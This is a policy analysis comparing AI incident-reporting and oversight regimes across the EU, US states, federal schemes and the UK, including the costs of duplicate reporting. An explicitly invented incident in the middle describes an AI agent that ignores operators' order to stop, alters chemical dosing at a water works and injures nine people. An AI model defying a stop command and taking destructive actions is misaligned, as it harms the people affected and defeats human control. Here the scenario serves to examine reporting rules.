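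### Where the state laws differ

California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, starting when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which can be before it has reached a firm conclusion. All three states also require developers to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In New York this warning does not replace the 72-hour report (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026).

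Suppose a developer learns on the morning of 1 March 2027 that it has lost control of a model and that somebody has died. It must report to New York and Illinois by the morning of 4 March and to California by 16 March. If it has signed the European Code and the incident also counts under the Code, it must report to the AI Office by 11 March. In Illinois the report goes to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, so the developer may have to report to five bodies, not counting any urgent warning to the police.

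The body that receives these documents is usually not the one that can punish the company. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports but cannot issue fines. Only the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty, by suing for up to $1 million per violation. In New York, the documents go to the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the Department of Financial Services. The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

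Illinois sets the same amounts for its main penalties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also lets the emergency management agency impose smaller fines through a registration system, as DIGIT can in New York. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that only the Attorney General can enforce the law, but this is true only of the main penalties.

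Under these systems, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts for official inquiries. Companies renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the facts change. A company that fails to file or to correct false information faces a fine of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. California has no equivalent system.

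Illinois goes further than the other two by requiring an annual independent audit. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside firm to check whether it has complied with the law's requirements on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The framework requirement itself also starts on that date, a year after the rest of the Act takes effect. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid it to copy them or take notes.

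The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe material deviations, and assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. Within 30 days the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. The Act gives these officials no right to the full version, so they will have to decide whether to investigate based on a copy that the company has redacted within the Act's limits.

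California and Illinois also protect employees who assess or manage these risks and report serious dangers or violations to the authorities. These employees may tell an overseer something that the official reports omit. Large developers in both states must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their officers and directors every quarter. New York's RAISE Act has no comparable provision.

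New York's law leaves more room than California's for new rules. DIGIT can adopt regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, such as having developers provide information after an incident or file their frameworks directly with the office. It can also refuse a developer's request to change the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas developers in California can choose another reasonable schedule themselves.

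It is hard to tell how actively New York will use these powers because its institutions are so new. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported the appointment of DIGIT's first full-time employee in September 2026. The registration portal opened on 10 November, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit a week later. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes a new research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. The centre could supply the expert questioning that the statute mostly lacks.

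In all three states, frameworks and transparency reports are public, though companies may remove trade secrets and security details if they describe the kind of information they removed. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests. Each state will instead publish anonymised information about incidents every year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The states may also pass incident reports to other parts of government, so a report sent to one overseer may reach others.

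*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents California's law as a way of gathering evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. According to the report, California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. No official in the three states can stop the release of a model on the ground that it is dangerous.

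The state fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million, while the registration fines in New York and Illinois would come to $365,000 after a full year of noncompliance. A state could bring several claims at once, and a public lawsuit may hurt a company more than the fine, but the European maximum is still far larger.

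### Washington and the other states

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. The nearest candidate is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill dated 23 July 2026 that covers developers of models above 10²⁶ operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). According to a report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is reworking it and may go ahead without her Republican partner. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. It would also set a minimum standard while allowing stricter state laws.

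State AI laws remain in force for now. The administration has tried to override them by other routes, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the main attempts is a statute.

The administration relies on consent in its own dealings with developers. A 2026 executive order creates a voluntary scheme for frontier models and, according to Mondaq, lets the director of the National Security Agency decide how much computing power brings a model under the scheme. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists government cybersecurity evaluations among the administration's voluntary measures. Voluntary arrangements predate the order. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their models for testing before and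 after release.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories and describes commitments on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is not legally enforceable, but it might still matter in court if a company falsely claimed in public to be following it, because the state laws forbid large developers from misleading people about how they manage catastrophic risk.

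Other states have so far added little. Connecticut adopted a narrower law in 2026. Tam summarizes it as dealing with internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, so it appears to require no regular filings to a regulator. A Utah legislator withdrew a bill that would have required published safety protocols and incident reports, but he plans to reintroduce it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

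### The United Kingdom and international commitments

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI, although the government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models. The government relies mainly on the AI Security Institute, which it founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Developers give the institute access to models, sometimes before release, and its researchers test them for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

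The institute can therefore ask detailed technical questions, which California's Office of Emergency Services has no express power to do. But it does not act as a regulator and cannot compel access, fine a company or delay a release. Any influence it has comes from its expertise and the company's wish to keep the relationship, a motive much like the one Schillemans and Aleksovska found among Danish administrators.

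No institution has the job of checking whether signatories keep the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and others later joined. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework in time for the Paris summit of February 2025, with thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless the company reduced them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, which is a stronger commitment than any the American state laws impose. Signatories report to the public and agreed to share more sensitive details with trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate".

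Later summits did not add an enforcement system to this. The Paris meeting ended in a general declaration that the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. At New Delhi in February 2026, companies made voluntary commitments about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. These commitments have little to do with severe risk.

The G7's Hiroshima process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) opened a common reporting framework for the code. Participating companies fill in a questionnaire on how they identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and govern themselves, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The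 OECD does not grade the answers or penalise participants for poor ones.

### Counting the overseers

The following table gives the position in December 2026, including state duties that start later.

| Regime | Models or companies covered | Overseers | What they receive, and when | Incident deadline | What the public sees | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice; duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Models above 10²⁵ operations, by presumption | AI Office; national authorities for some incidents | Notification within two weeks; framework within five business days; model report by release | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | Summaries where useful for managing risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; recall of the model |
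| California SB 53; since January 2026 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | Internal-use summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Framework; transparency report; yearly anonymised incident data | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act; from January 2027 | As in California | DIGIT; Attorney General | Internal-use summary every three months; disclosure statement every two years | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for registration failures |
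| Illinois SB 315; from January 2027, framework and audit from 2028 | As in California | Emergency management agency; Attorney General | Internal-use summary every three months; yearly disclosure statement; redacted yearly audit | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | As in California, plus the redacted audit | As in New York |
| US executive order, 2026 | National Security Agency director sets the threshold | Federal evaluators | Voluntary participation | None binding | Not fixed by statute | None |
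| White House accord, September 2026 | Six signatories | White House; outside auditors | Commitments on internal controls and audits | None binding | Not fixed by statute | None |
| UK testing | Developers that agree | AI Security Institute | Access to models, by agreement | None | Results the institute publishes | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Signatories | No designated body | Safety framework, by February 2025 | None | Framework, less sensitive details | None |
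| G7 Hiroshima framework, since 2025 | Organisations that volunteer | OECD | Questionnaire | None | The answers | None |

A large American developer may sign the European Code and the White House accord, take part in the federal evaluations, let the British institute test its models and answer the OECD's questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI come close to doing all of this. From 1 January 2027, seven public bodies will have a statutory role in overseeing such a developer: the AI Office, California's Office of Emergency Services, DIGIT, the Illinois emergency management agency, and the Attorneys General of California, New York and Illinois. The developer will also deal by agreement with the federal evaluators, the White House, the British institute and the OECD, bringing the total to eleven bodies. In December 2026, before the New York and Illinois laws take effect, only three bodies have a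 statutory role.

Six of the eleven can impose a penalty or ask a court for one. These six are every statutory body except California's Office of Emergency Services, counting the AI Office and the Commission, which formally issues the fines, as one body.

The total counts the two offices in each state separately, because one mainly collects information and the other goes to court. It leaves out the national authorities of EU member states, the private auditors who start work under Illinois law in 2028, and the Seoul commitments, which have no designated recipient. It also omits the US Congress, whose committees can summon executives. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats, who won both chambers in November 2026, have signalled that their oversight will cover AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents.

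Of the six bodies that can penalize a developer, only the European Commission and three state Attorneys General can do so for hiding an incident or ignoring its own safety framework. DIGIT and the Illinois agency can fine a developer only over its registration and the related fees.

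## The cost of reporting the same facts many times

From January 2027, a large American developer may have to describe the same model, and sometimes the same accident, to as many as eleven bodies. The Dutch agencies with an extra board found the additional reporting a small burden, but that board was their only extra overseer and mostly read existing documents.

Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it can help a user break into computer networks. One overseer wants the finding in a report due by the day of release, another in a quarterly summary of risks from internal use, and a third in the answers to a questionnaire. A compliance officer can fill in the company's details, but only the few people who designed or ran the test can say how reliable it was or whether the model's safeguards would stop a determined attacker. They correct the draft and answer the overseer's follow-up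 questions, then do much the same for the next form, which may define a dangerous capability differently. This takes time they could spend running other tests.

Reporting the same facts many times has two kinds of cost. Transaction costs are what the company pays to produce the reports, such as salaries, lawyers' fees and auditors' bills. Opportunity costs are the value of what the same people would otherwise have done. If the head of a biological-risk team spends ten hours checking a filing, the company pays a few thousand dollars for that time, a negligible amount for a company of this size. It also loses ten hours of work on biological risk that perhaps nobody else there could do. The company can hire another lawyer within weeks, but it may need a year or more to replace the expert.

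### A time budget

A simple model shows when this becomes serious. It is illustrative, and the numbers don't describe any real company. Let *T* be the hours that the people who understand a model's risks have available in some period, *b* the hours they need to establish the facts once, *a* the hours they need to tailor those facts to one report, and *n* the number of reports. The time left for other work is

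*T* − *b* − *n* × *a*.

With *T* = 100, *b* = 20, *a* = 3 and *n* = 6, the reports take 38 hours and 62 remain. An extra overseer adds only three hours. If the experts had to establish the facts again for each report, six reports would take 6 × (20 + 3) = 138 hours, and they would run out of time during the fifth.

Real cases probably fall somewhere in between, because two overseers may want mostly the same facts but define a threshold differently or ask about a different period. Suppose that each report after the first requires the experts to redo some fraction of the original fact-finding:

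| Share of the fact-finding repeated for each later report | Hours spent on six reports | Hours left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 62 |
| A quarter | 63 | 37 |
| Half | 88 | 12 |
| All | 138 | −38 |

Every row has six reports, but in some the experts keep most of their time and in others they lose all of it. The difference depends mostly on whether the overseers' questions are similar enough for one investigation to answer them. If so, replacing six forms with one saves 15 hours. If not, a common form that still contained six different sets of questions would save very little, while common definitions could save up to 100 hours.

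The model leaves out some things that would lighten the burden. Companies can train more experts, so *T* grows over time, and the second year's reports can reuse the first year's text. But the model also counts all hours equally, so it understates the burden after an accident, when the experts have to answer several overseers in the same few days.

### Why reports tend to come first

The time budget assumes that the experts finish their reports first and give other work whatever time is left. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), gives a reason to expect this. In its model, a worker divides attention between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Rewarding the measurable tasks makes the worker do more of them, and when the tasks compete for the same attention, the worker puts less effort into the others. For example,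 a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores has reason to spend less time encouraging their curiosity. The model can therefore explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives.

In the strictest version, the worker cares only about total effort and earns a bonus α₁ for each hour on the first task and α₂ for each hour on the second. If α₁ is larger than α₂, the worker spends every hour on the first task. An employer who can't measure the second task has to set α₂ to zero, so even a small bonus on the first task leaves no hours for the second.

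Overseers of frontier developers are in a similar position. An Attorney General can easily prove that a report arrived four days late, but would find it much harder to prove that an engineer should have spent another week on a puzzling test result. No law sets a deadline for investigating such a result. A manager with a puzzling result and a report due on Thursday will usually deal with the report first, and a report is often due when several overseers set different dates.

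This finding is less worrying than it sounds if the developer has its own reasons to investigate the puzzling result, such as fear of a disaster or its staff's professional pride. The finding also depends on reporting and investigating competing with each other. When writing the report makes the investigation easier, rewarding one will encourage the other.

### An invented incident

This incident is invented, but its deadlines come from the rules that will apply in 2027. At 9 a.m. on Monday 7 June 2027, a German water company tells an American developer that an AI agent built on the developer's model has caused an accident at a treatment works. The operators ordered the agent to stop, but it carried on, changed the chemical dosing and damaged the control equipment beyond repair. Nine people are in hospital, and the same agent is still running at two other works. The developer sells its model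 in Europe, has signed the European Code of Practice, and is subject to the laws of California and New York. After checking its own logs, it has little doubt that its model was involved.

The state laws probably apply even though the harm occurred in Germany. In the text published by the New York State Senate, New York's duty covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", wherever it happens. California's wording is similar.

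| Deadline | Who receives it | What the developer must write |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 8 June, 9 a.m. | A police or public safety authority with jurisdiction, under both state laws | A warning that people near the other two works are in imminent danger |
| Wednesday 9 June | AI Office, and possibly a national authority | An initial report on what happened and when, the harm, the people affected, the model's part in it and the response so far |
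| Thursday 10 June, 9 a.m. | DIGIT, New York | A short report, much like California's |
| Tuesday 22 June | California's Office of Emergency Services | The date, why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model |
| 7 July and 4 August | AI Office | Updates, at least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident |
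| 15 October, if the developer resolves it on 16 August | AI Office | A final report |

Illinois would add two more recipients on the Thursday. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the Code also requires a root cause analysis, which the developer is unlikely to have after two days, so most of that work will go into the later reports. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the developer must keep its records for five years.

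Most of this is easy, because the European report is the longest and the developer can cut it down for the two states. Explaining why the incident qualifies is harder. Under the state laws, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) sets out, injuries count when they result from loss of control of the model, among other causes. The Code's two-day deadline applies when the model is involved in serious damage to critical infrastructure. The logs are enough to establish that involvement and damage, but to decide whether there was a loss of control, the engineers have to find out whether the order to stop reached the agent. If a broken connection blocked it, the agent may not have escaped anyone's control, and the developer may not have to report to the states at all.

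They may not know by Thursday. New York's clock starts when the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief, so the developer would probably report a loss of control and say it is still investigating. If the engineers find the broken connection on 18 June, the developer must then decide what to tell California, send New York a correction and make sure the July update to the AI Office agrees with both. Lawyers will want to check every sentence, because a prosecutor or an injured person's lawyer could compare the three accounts. The European Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice.

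All these documents together might take a few hundred hours over four months, which a large developer can manage. But the warning and two of the reports are due between Monday morning and Thursday morning, when the engineers who understand the agent also have to find out whether the other two works are safe and shut the agent down there. Their time is far more valuable during those three days than in August.

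### Cyberattacks and the forms that follow

American companies that suffer cyberattacks already face this problem on a larger scale. A 2023 report by the US Department of Homeland Security found that 22 federal agencies administered 45 requirements to report such attacks, and that seven new or amended requirements were under consideration, according to the summary in *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2023). State and foreign rules came on top of these.

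The rules differed in what counted as an incident, how long a company had to report it, when that period began, what the report had to contain and how to send it. Nuclear facilities had between one and eight hours to report, while some consumer privacy rules allowed up to two months. Some agencies ran online portals and others accepted post or fax. Only a few accepted another agency's form. One agency could also require two reports about the same event. A telephone company that suffered an outage and lost customers' data in the same attack had to report the outage to the Federal Communications Commission and, under another of the Commission's rules, the data breach to law enforcement agencies.

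GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, repeats the department's warning that different deadlines and triggers could confuse a company in the first hours after an attack. It also notes that having different channels gives agencies alternatives if one system is down. Companies also complained that federal agencies contacted them without coordinating, which wasted time during the response. Rob Silvers, the official who led the work, said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that victims "need to focus on responding to incidents".

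As a remedy, the department proposed a standard 72-hour deadline for most incidents, starting when a company reasonably believes that a reportable incident has occurred. New York's AI law uses the same period and nearly the same trigger, but California's law and the European Code do not. The three deadlines in the invented incident therefore repeat a problem that the federal government had described four years earlier.

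The report counted rules but didn't measure the hours spent complying with them, for which industry groups have offered figures. The ONCD's *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024) covers 86 responses to a consultation by the White House's cyber office. A financial industry council said in its response that many heads of security spend 30 to 50 per cent of their time or more on regulatory compliance, and many respondents said that compliance spending drew resources away from security. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, found in a survey of its members that the average bank's management spent 42 per cent of its time on compliance in 2023. According to MeriTalk, one of the institute's vice presidents told Congress that cybersecurity teams in finance spend more than 70 per cent of their time on compliance.

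These figures concern different people, so they don't contradict one another, but all come from organisations that want lighter regulation. They also don't specify what counts as compliance. A security team that installs stronger login checks because a regulator demanded them could record all of that work as compliance, even though it makes the bank safer. The figures cover the burden of all regulation, including rules that don't overlap with any others. They are good evidence that security managers feel short of time, but they don't show reliably how much of that time goes to duplicate reporting.

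Overseers run short of time as well. The GAO report found that the cybersecurity agency preparing to receive incident reports lacked the staff and technology to handle them, and that agencies were still sharing reports by hand. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who chaired the drafting of the European Code's safety chapter called the AI Office's staff exceptional but "not many", and said that its staff constantly had to meet urgent deadlines. An official with too many reports to read is likely to send a developer questions that its reports have already answered.

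### Quality reporting at one hospital

The best measurement of reporting costs comes from health care. American hospitals report infections, deaths and other outcomes to federal and state programmes, which use the figures to compare hospitals and set payments. *The Volume and Cost of Quality Metric Reporting*, published in the medical journal JAMA in June 2023, examined one hospital, Johns Hopkins in Baltimore. The researchers interviewed the staff who did the reporting, worked out how long each step took and multiplied the time by the staff's pay. They left out work on improving care.

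In 2018 Johns Hopkins Hospital reported 162 different measures, which took an estimated 108,478 hours, or roughly the work of 54 full-time employees. HealthLeaders, a trade publication, puts the cost at about $5.04 million in staff time and another $600,000 in vendor fees. Measures based on insurance claims cost about $37,600 each a year, and those that staff extracted by hand from patients' records cost about $33,900. Measures produced electronically took far fewer hours and cost far less, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study at Johns Hopkins Suggests Quality Improvement of Hospital Quality Metrics* (2023).

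The study separates reporting from improvement, so it avoids the problem with the banks' figures. It shows that reporting alone can occupy dozens of people at one institution. It also supports the main lesson of the time budget, that the time a report takes depends heavily on whether the organisation already holds the facts in usable form.

The hospital study is less informative about opportunity costs. The staff costs work out at about $46 an hour, so most of the hours probably came from people paid well below a senior doctor. The hospital may therefore be more like a developer that hires a large compliance team than one that interrupts its best researchers. The study also covers only one large teaching hospital in one year, with far more measures than any AI law requires.

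### Estimates for AI companies

Nobody appears to have published an estimate in 2025 or 2026 of what the new reporting duties cost a frontier developer. The European Code gives no figure and, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, says only that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". Developers presumably know roughly what they spend, but they have not given a breakdown.

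The nearest estimate comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo for policymakers. It estimated the cost of the duties that the European Parliament was proposing for general-purpose models, including evaluations, technical documentation and quality management. It assumed that each model would need five full-time staff for three months, at San Francisco salaries. If each person cost $400,000 a year, that would come to $500,000 per model, a thousandth of the revenue at which the American state laws treat a company as a large developer. The final Act differs from that draft, and the memo predates the state laws. The true cost could be several times higher and still be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

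The larger estimates of compliance costs in circulation are not about frontier developers. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats an estimate from 2021 that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17 per cent of the cost of an AI system, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. For a model that cost $500 million to train, 17 per cent would be $85 million, enough to employ more than 200 specialists for a year at $400,000 each, which seems more than compliance would require.

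*How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, draws on an official Californian estimate for privacy risk assessments. The state's economists expected each firm to need 120 hours in the first year, at an average of $56.40 an hour, or about $6,800. That rate mixes the pay of clerks, compliance officers and lawyers, which is reasonable for paperwork but would badly understate the hourly cost of the few people who can judge whether a model is dangerous.

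*Computational Compliance* argues that developers will have little choice but to automate compliance. AI models can already turn one set of facts into several reports, which would reduce the work of tailoring each one. But an expert still has to check each version, and automation doesn't help when overseers want facts that nobody has established.

### Safety work that a report requires

Time spent on a report often contributes to safety, although the discussion above counts it as lost. A developer cannot tell an overseer how its model performs on a test of biological knowledge without running the test. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Code gives developers a powerful incentive to adopt measurably safer practices. That was a forecast, published the week the Code appeared, but the mechanism is plausible. The people who drafted the Code's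 safety chapter meant its reports to describe work the company had to do.

How much credit the overseer deserves depends on what the company would have done without the requirement. If it would have run the biological test anyway, the overseer has added only the hours spent writing it up. Otherwise, the requirement has produced new safety work, which is a gain if the hours came from product development. But the experts might instead have dropped a more useful test to make time for the required one. Overseers can't easily tell which happened, and a published report won't show it.

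In the time budget, suppose that 15 of the 20 hours of fact-finding went on tests that a careful company ought to run. Reporting then takes 23 hours rather than 38, and 77 of the 100 hours go to safety work of some kind. Most of the remaining reporting time is the 18 hours spent tailoring six reports, which the argument does little to justify. The company may have run a test only because the first report required it. A sixth report on the same result, in different words, adds three hours of writing and no testing. A test that only one overseer requires takes the company much more time than that, but may be well worth it.

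## Where the demands on developers conflict

Koppell's disorder arises only when an organization faces demands that no single course of action can meet. Eleven overseers and a long list of documents would keep a developer busy even if no two overseers wanted incompatible things, so finding conflicts requires comparing the developer's duties pair by pair.

### A test for conflict

A duty can be treated as the set of all actions that would satisfy it. A duty to report an accident within 15 days has a large set, because a report on any of those days would do. Two duties, with sets *A* and *B*, can be related in one of four ways. The examples in the table concern a caterer who serves a wedding under both the venue's rules and the town's.

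| Kind | Relation between the sets | The caterer's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | *A* and *B* are the same | Venue and town both say to keep the fish at 5 °C or colder. |
| Nested | *A* lies entirely inside *B* | The venue says 5 °C or colder, the town 8 °C or colder. Keeping the fish at 5 °C satisfies both. |
| Additive | *A* and *B* overlap, but neither contains the other | The venue wants a list of allergens, and the town wants a fire certificate. |
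| Contradictory | *A* and *B* have no action in common | The venue says to throw the leftovers away, and the town says to give them to a food bank. |

Only a contradictory pair of demands creates the conflict that Koppell described. Meeting an additive pair takes time or money, and meeting a nested pair takes only what the stricter rule requires.

A company can satisfy every duty that applies in a market by leaving it, so if withdrawal counted as an action, hardly any pair of duties would be contradictory. The sets therefore include only actions a company could take while operating in both places. Any two reporting duties are, strictly speaking, at least additive, because a report sent to Brussels doesn't reach Sacramento. Comparing what the reports must contain and when they are due is more informative, though each recipient still adds a filing.

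Most duties on frontier developers require them to write, publish or send something, and sending one document seldom prevents a company from sending another. Duties usually contradict each other only when one prohibits something, as a secrecy rule does, or when a company can do something in only one way. For example, a developer can offer different versions of a product in Europe and America, but anyone in the world can read a document on its website.

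### Six straightforward pairs

| Duties compared | Kind | An action that satisfies both |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois | Identical | Use one definition |
| Computation thresholds of 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in the states | Nested | Apply the safety duties to every model above 10²⁵ |
| Systemic risk in the EU, catastrophic risk in the states | Nested, with a small remainder | Assess the European risks, and add the risks of internal use |
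| Incident deadlines of 2 to 15 days in the EU, 72 hours in New York and Illinois, 15 days in California | Nested in time | Report to everybody by the earliest deadline |
| A "high-level" description in the European framework, a description "in detail" in New York's | Nested | Write the detailed version |
| Illinois's yearly audit and a yearly check proposed in New York | Additive | Have one auditor answer both sets of questions |

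A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the European duties alone, and one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ falls under both. These thresholds may change. The version of the AI Act in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* requires the Commission to amend its threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, and from January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update that state's definitions. Even if the European threshold rose above the American one, the laws would not conflict, because neither forbids companies to test models outside its scope.

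The definitions of risk differ more. The definition of systemic risk reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* includes serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The Code of Practice names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The states' definition of catastrophic risk covers roughly the first three and sets a minimum scale of harm. A company that has examined the four European risks has therefore done most of the work the states require.

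The remainder is mainly internal use. The state definition covers harm from a developer's own use of a model, even one it never sells, whereas the European duties mostly concern models on the market. A company may also have to analyse the same danger twice, once to judge whether a single incident could kill more than 50 people and again to judge whether the risk would significantly affect the European market. The states exclude some dangers, such as information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, but these exclusions don't narrow what a company must examine for Europe.

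A developer can meet different reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest, but which overseer sets it depends on the incident. After an attack on a power station, the AI Office has the shortest deadline, at two days. After a death, the AI Office allows ten days and New York only 72 hours. A developer that always reported to everyone within two days would meet all of these deadlines, though the states also require a warning to a suitable authority within 24 hours when life is in imminent danger. Such early reports would contain more guesses, and the states punish misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, according to AGORA's text of the Californian law, the ban doesn't apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances, and a developer may amend an incident report later. New York and Illinois have the same provisions, so the demands for speed and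 accuracy don't contradict each other.

The state deadlines create a temptation not to look for incidents. They start only when a developer discovers an incident or learns enough to believe one has occurred, so a company that doesn't look will have fewer reports to write. The European Code makes it harder to avoid finding them. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must watch media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report problems. Any incident a signatory finds this way also counts as discovered under California's rules.

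No audit proposal mentioned here asks for more than one audit a year. If a government required one every six months, a developer that met that demand would also meet the annual one, as long as the auditor asked the same questions. Differences in the questions matter more. The bill that Senator Gounardes introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026) would have an outside verifier check whether a developer kept to its framework, as Illinois does. The verifier would also report where the framework needs more clarity, whether the redactions were lawful, and whether the company's public statements contradict the findings. From 2029, New York would accept only verifiers that it had accredited. A developer whose Illinois auditor lacked that accreditation might need to hire a second firm, which would be expensive but possible.

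According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 53 also required annual audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law has no such requirement.

Legislators created some of this harmony on purpose. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that New York replaced its computation-based definition of a large frontier developer with one based on revenue. California overrides city and county rules from 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. All three laws also specify that their duties apply in addition to those under other laws. Their drafters evidently expected developers to meet all of these duties and believed they could.

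### Publication and security

State law requires a large developer to publish how it protects the weights of unreleased models, but a detailed account would help someone steal them. Similarly, an assessment that named the step in making a pathogen where a model was most useful would help someone trying to make one. In Koppell's terms, transparency conflicts with responsibility here, because a competent security engineer would refuse to publish such details.

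All three state laws address this by letting a developer redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other federal or state law. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that material, and must keep the full text for five years. The EU relies more on confidential disclosure. The AI Office receives the full framework, the public sees at most a summary, and Article 55 of the Act requires officials to keep what they receive confidential, including trade secrets.

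A developer can thus meet both demands by publishing a redacted framework in America and sending the full text to Brussels. The demands are additive, but redaction has drawbacks. The developer decides what needs to be removed, and California gives no official an automatic right to see the original. It could describe an embarrassing weakness as a security detail, and outsiders would struggle to tell. The auditor in Illinois will be better placed, because it will see unredacted documents and check compliance with the section that contains the redaction rules. New York's proposed verifier would be explicitly instructed to check redactions.

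Confidential disclosure also means that more people hold sensitive information. New York's office has discretion to pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. Under the New York State Legislature's text, it "may consider" the security risks when it does so, whereas California and Illinois require officials to "strongly consider" them. Somebody could steal or leak any extra copy, so an additional overseer may burden a developer even if it reads the documents carefully and asks no questions.

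American secrecy law could prevent a developer from giving European regulators the evidence they request. Suppose a US agency tests a model, finds that it gives useful advice on nuclear weapons, and classifies the result. If the AI Office then asks the developer for all its evidence on nuclear risk, the developer can't fully comply without breaking American law, unless the European side accepts that law as a reason to withhold the result. The state laws' national security exception doesn't help, because it applies to documents that the developer publishes under those laws. Such conflicts become more likely as governments do more of the testing themselves.

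### Fines for breaking one's own promises

The three states can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. They also want the framework to be informative, but the threat of fines works against this because the developer chooses the wording and can reduce its risk by being vague.

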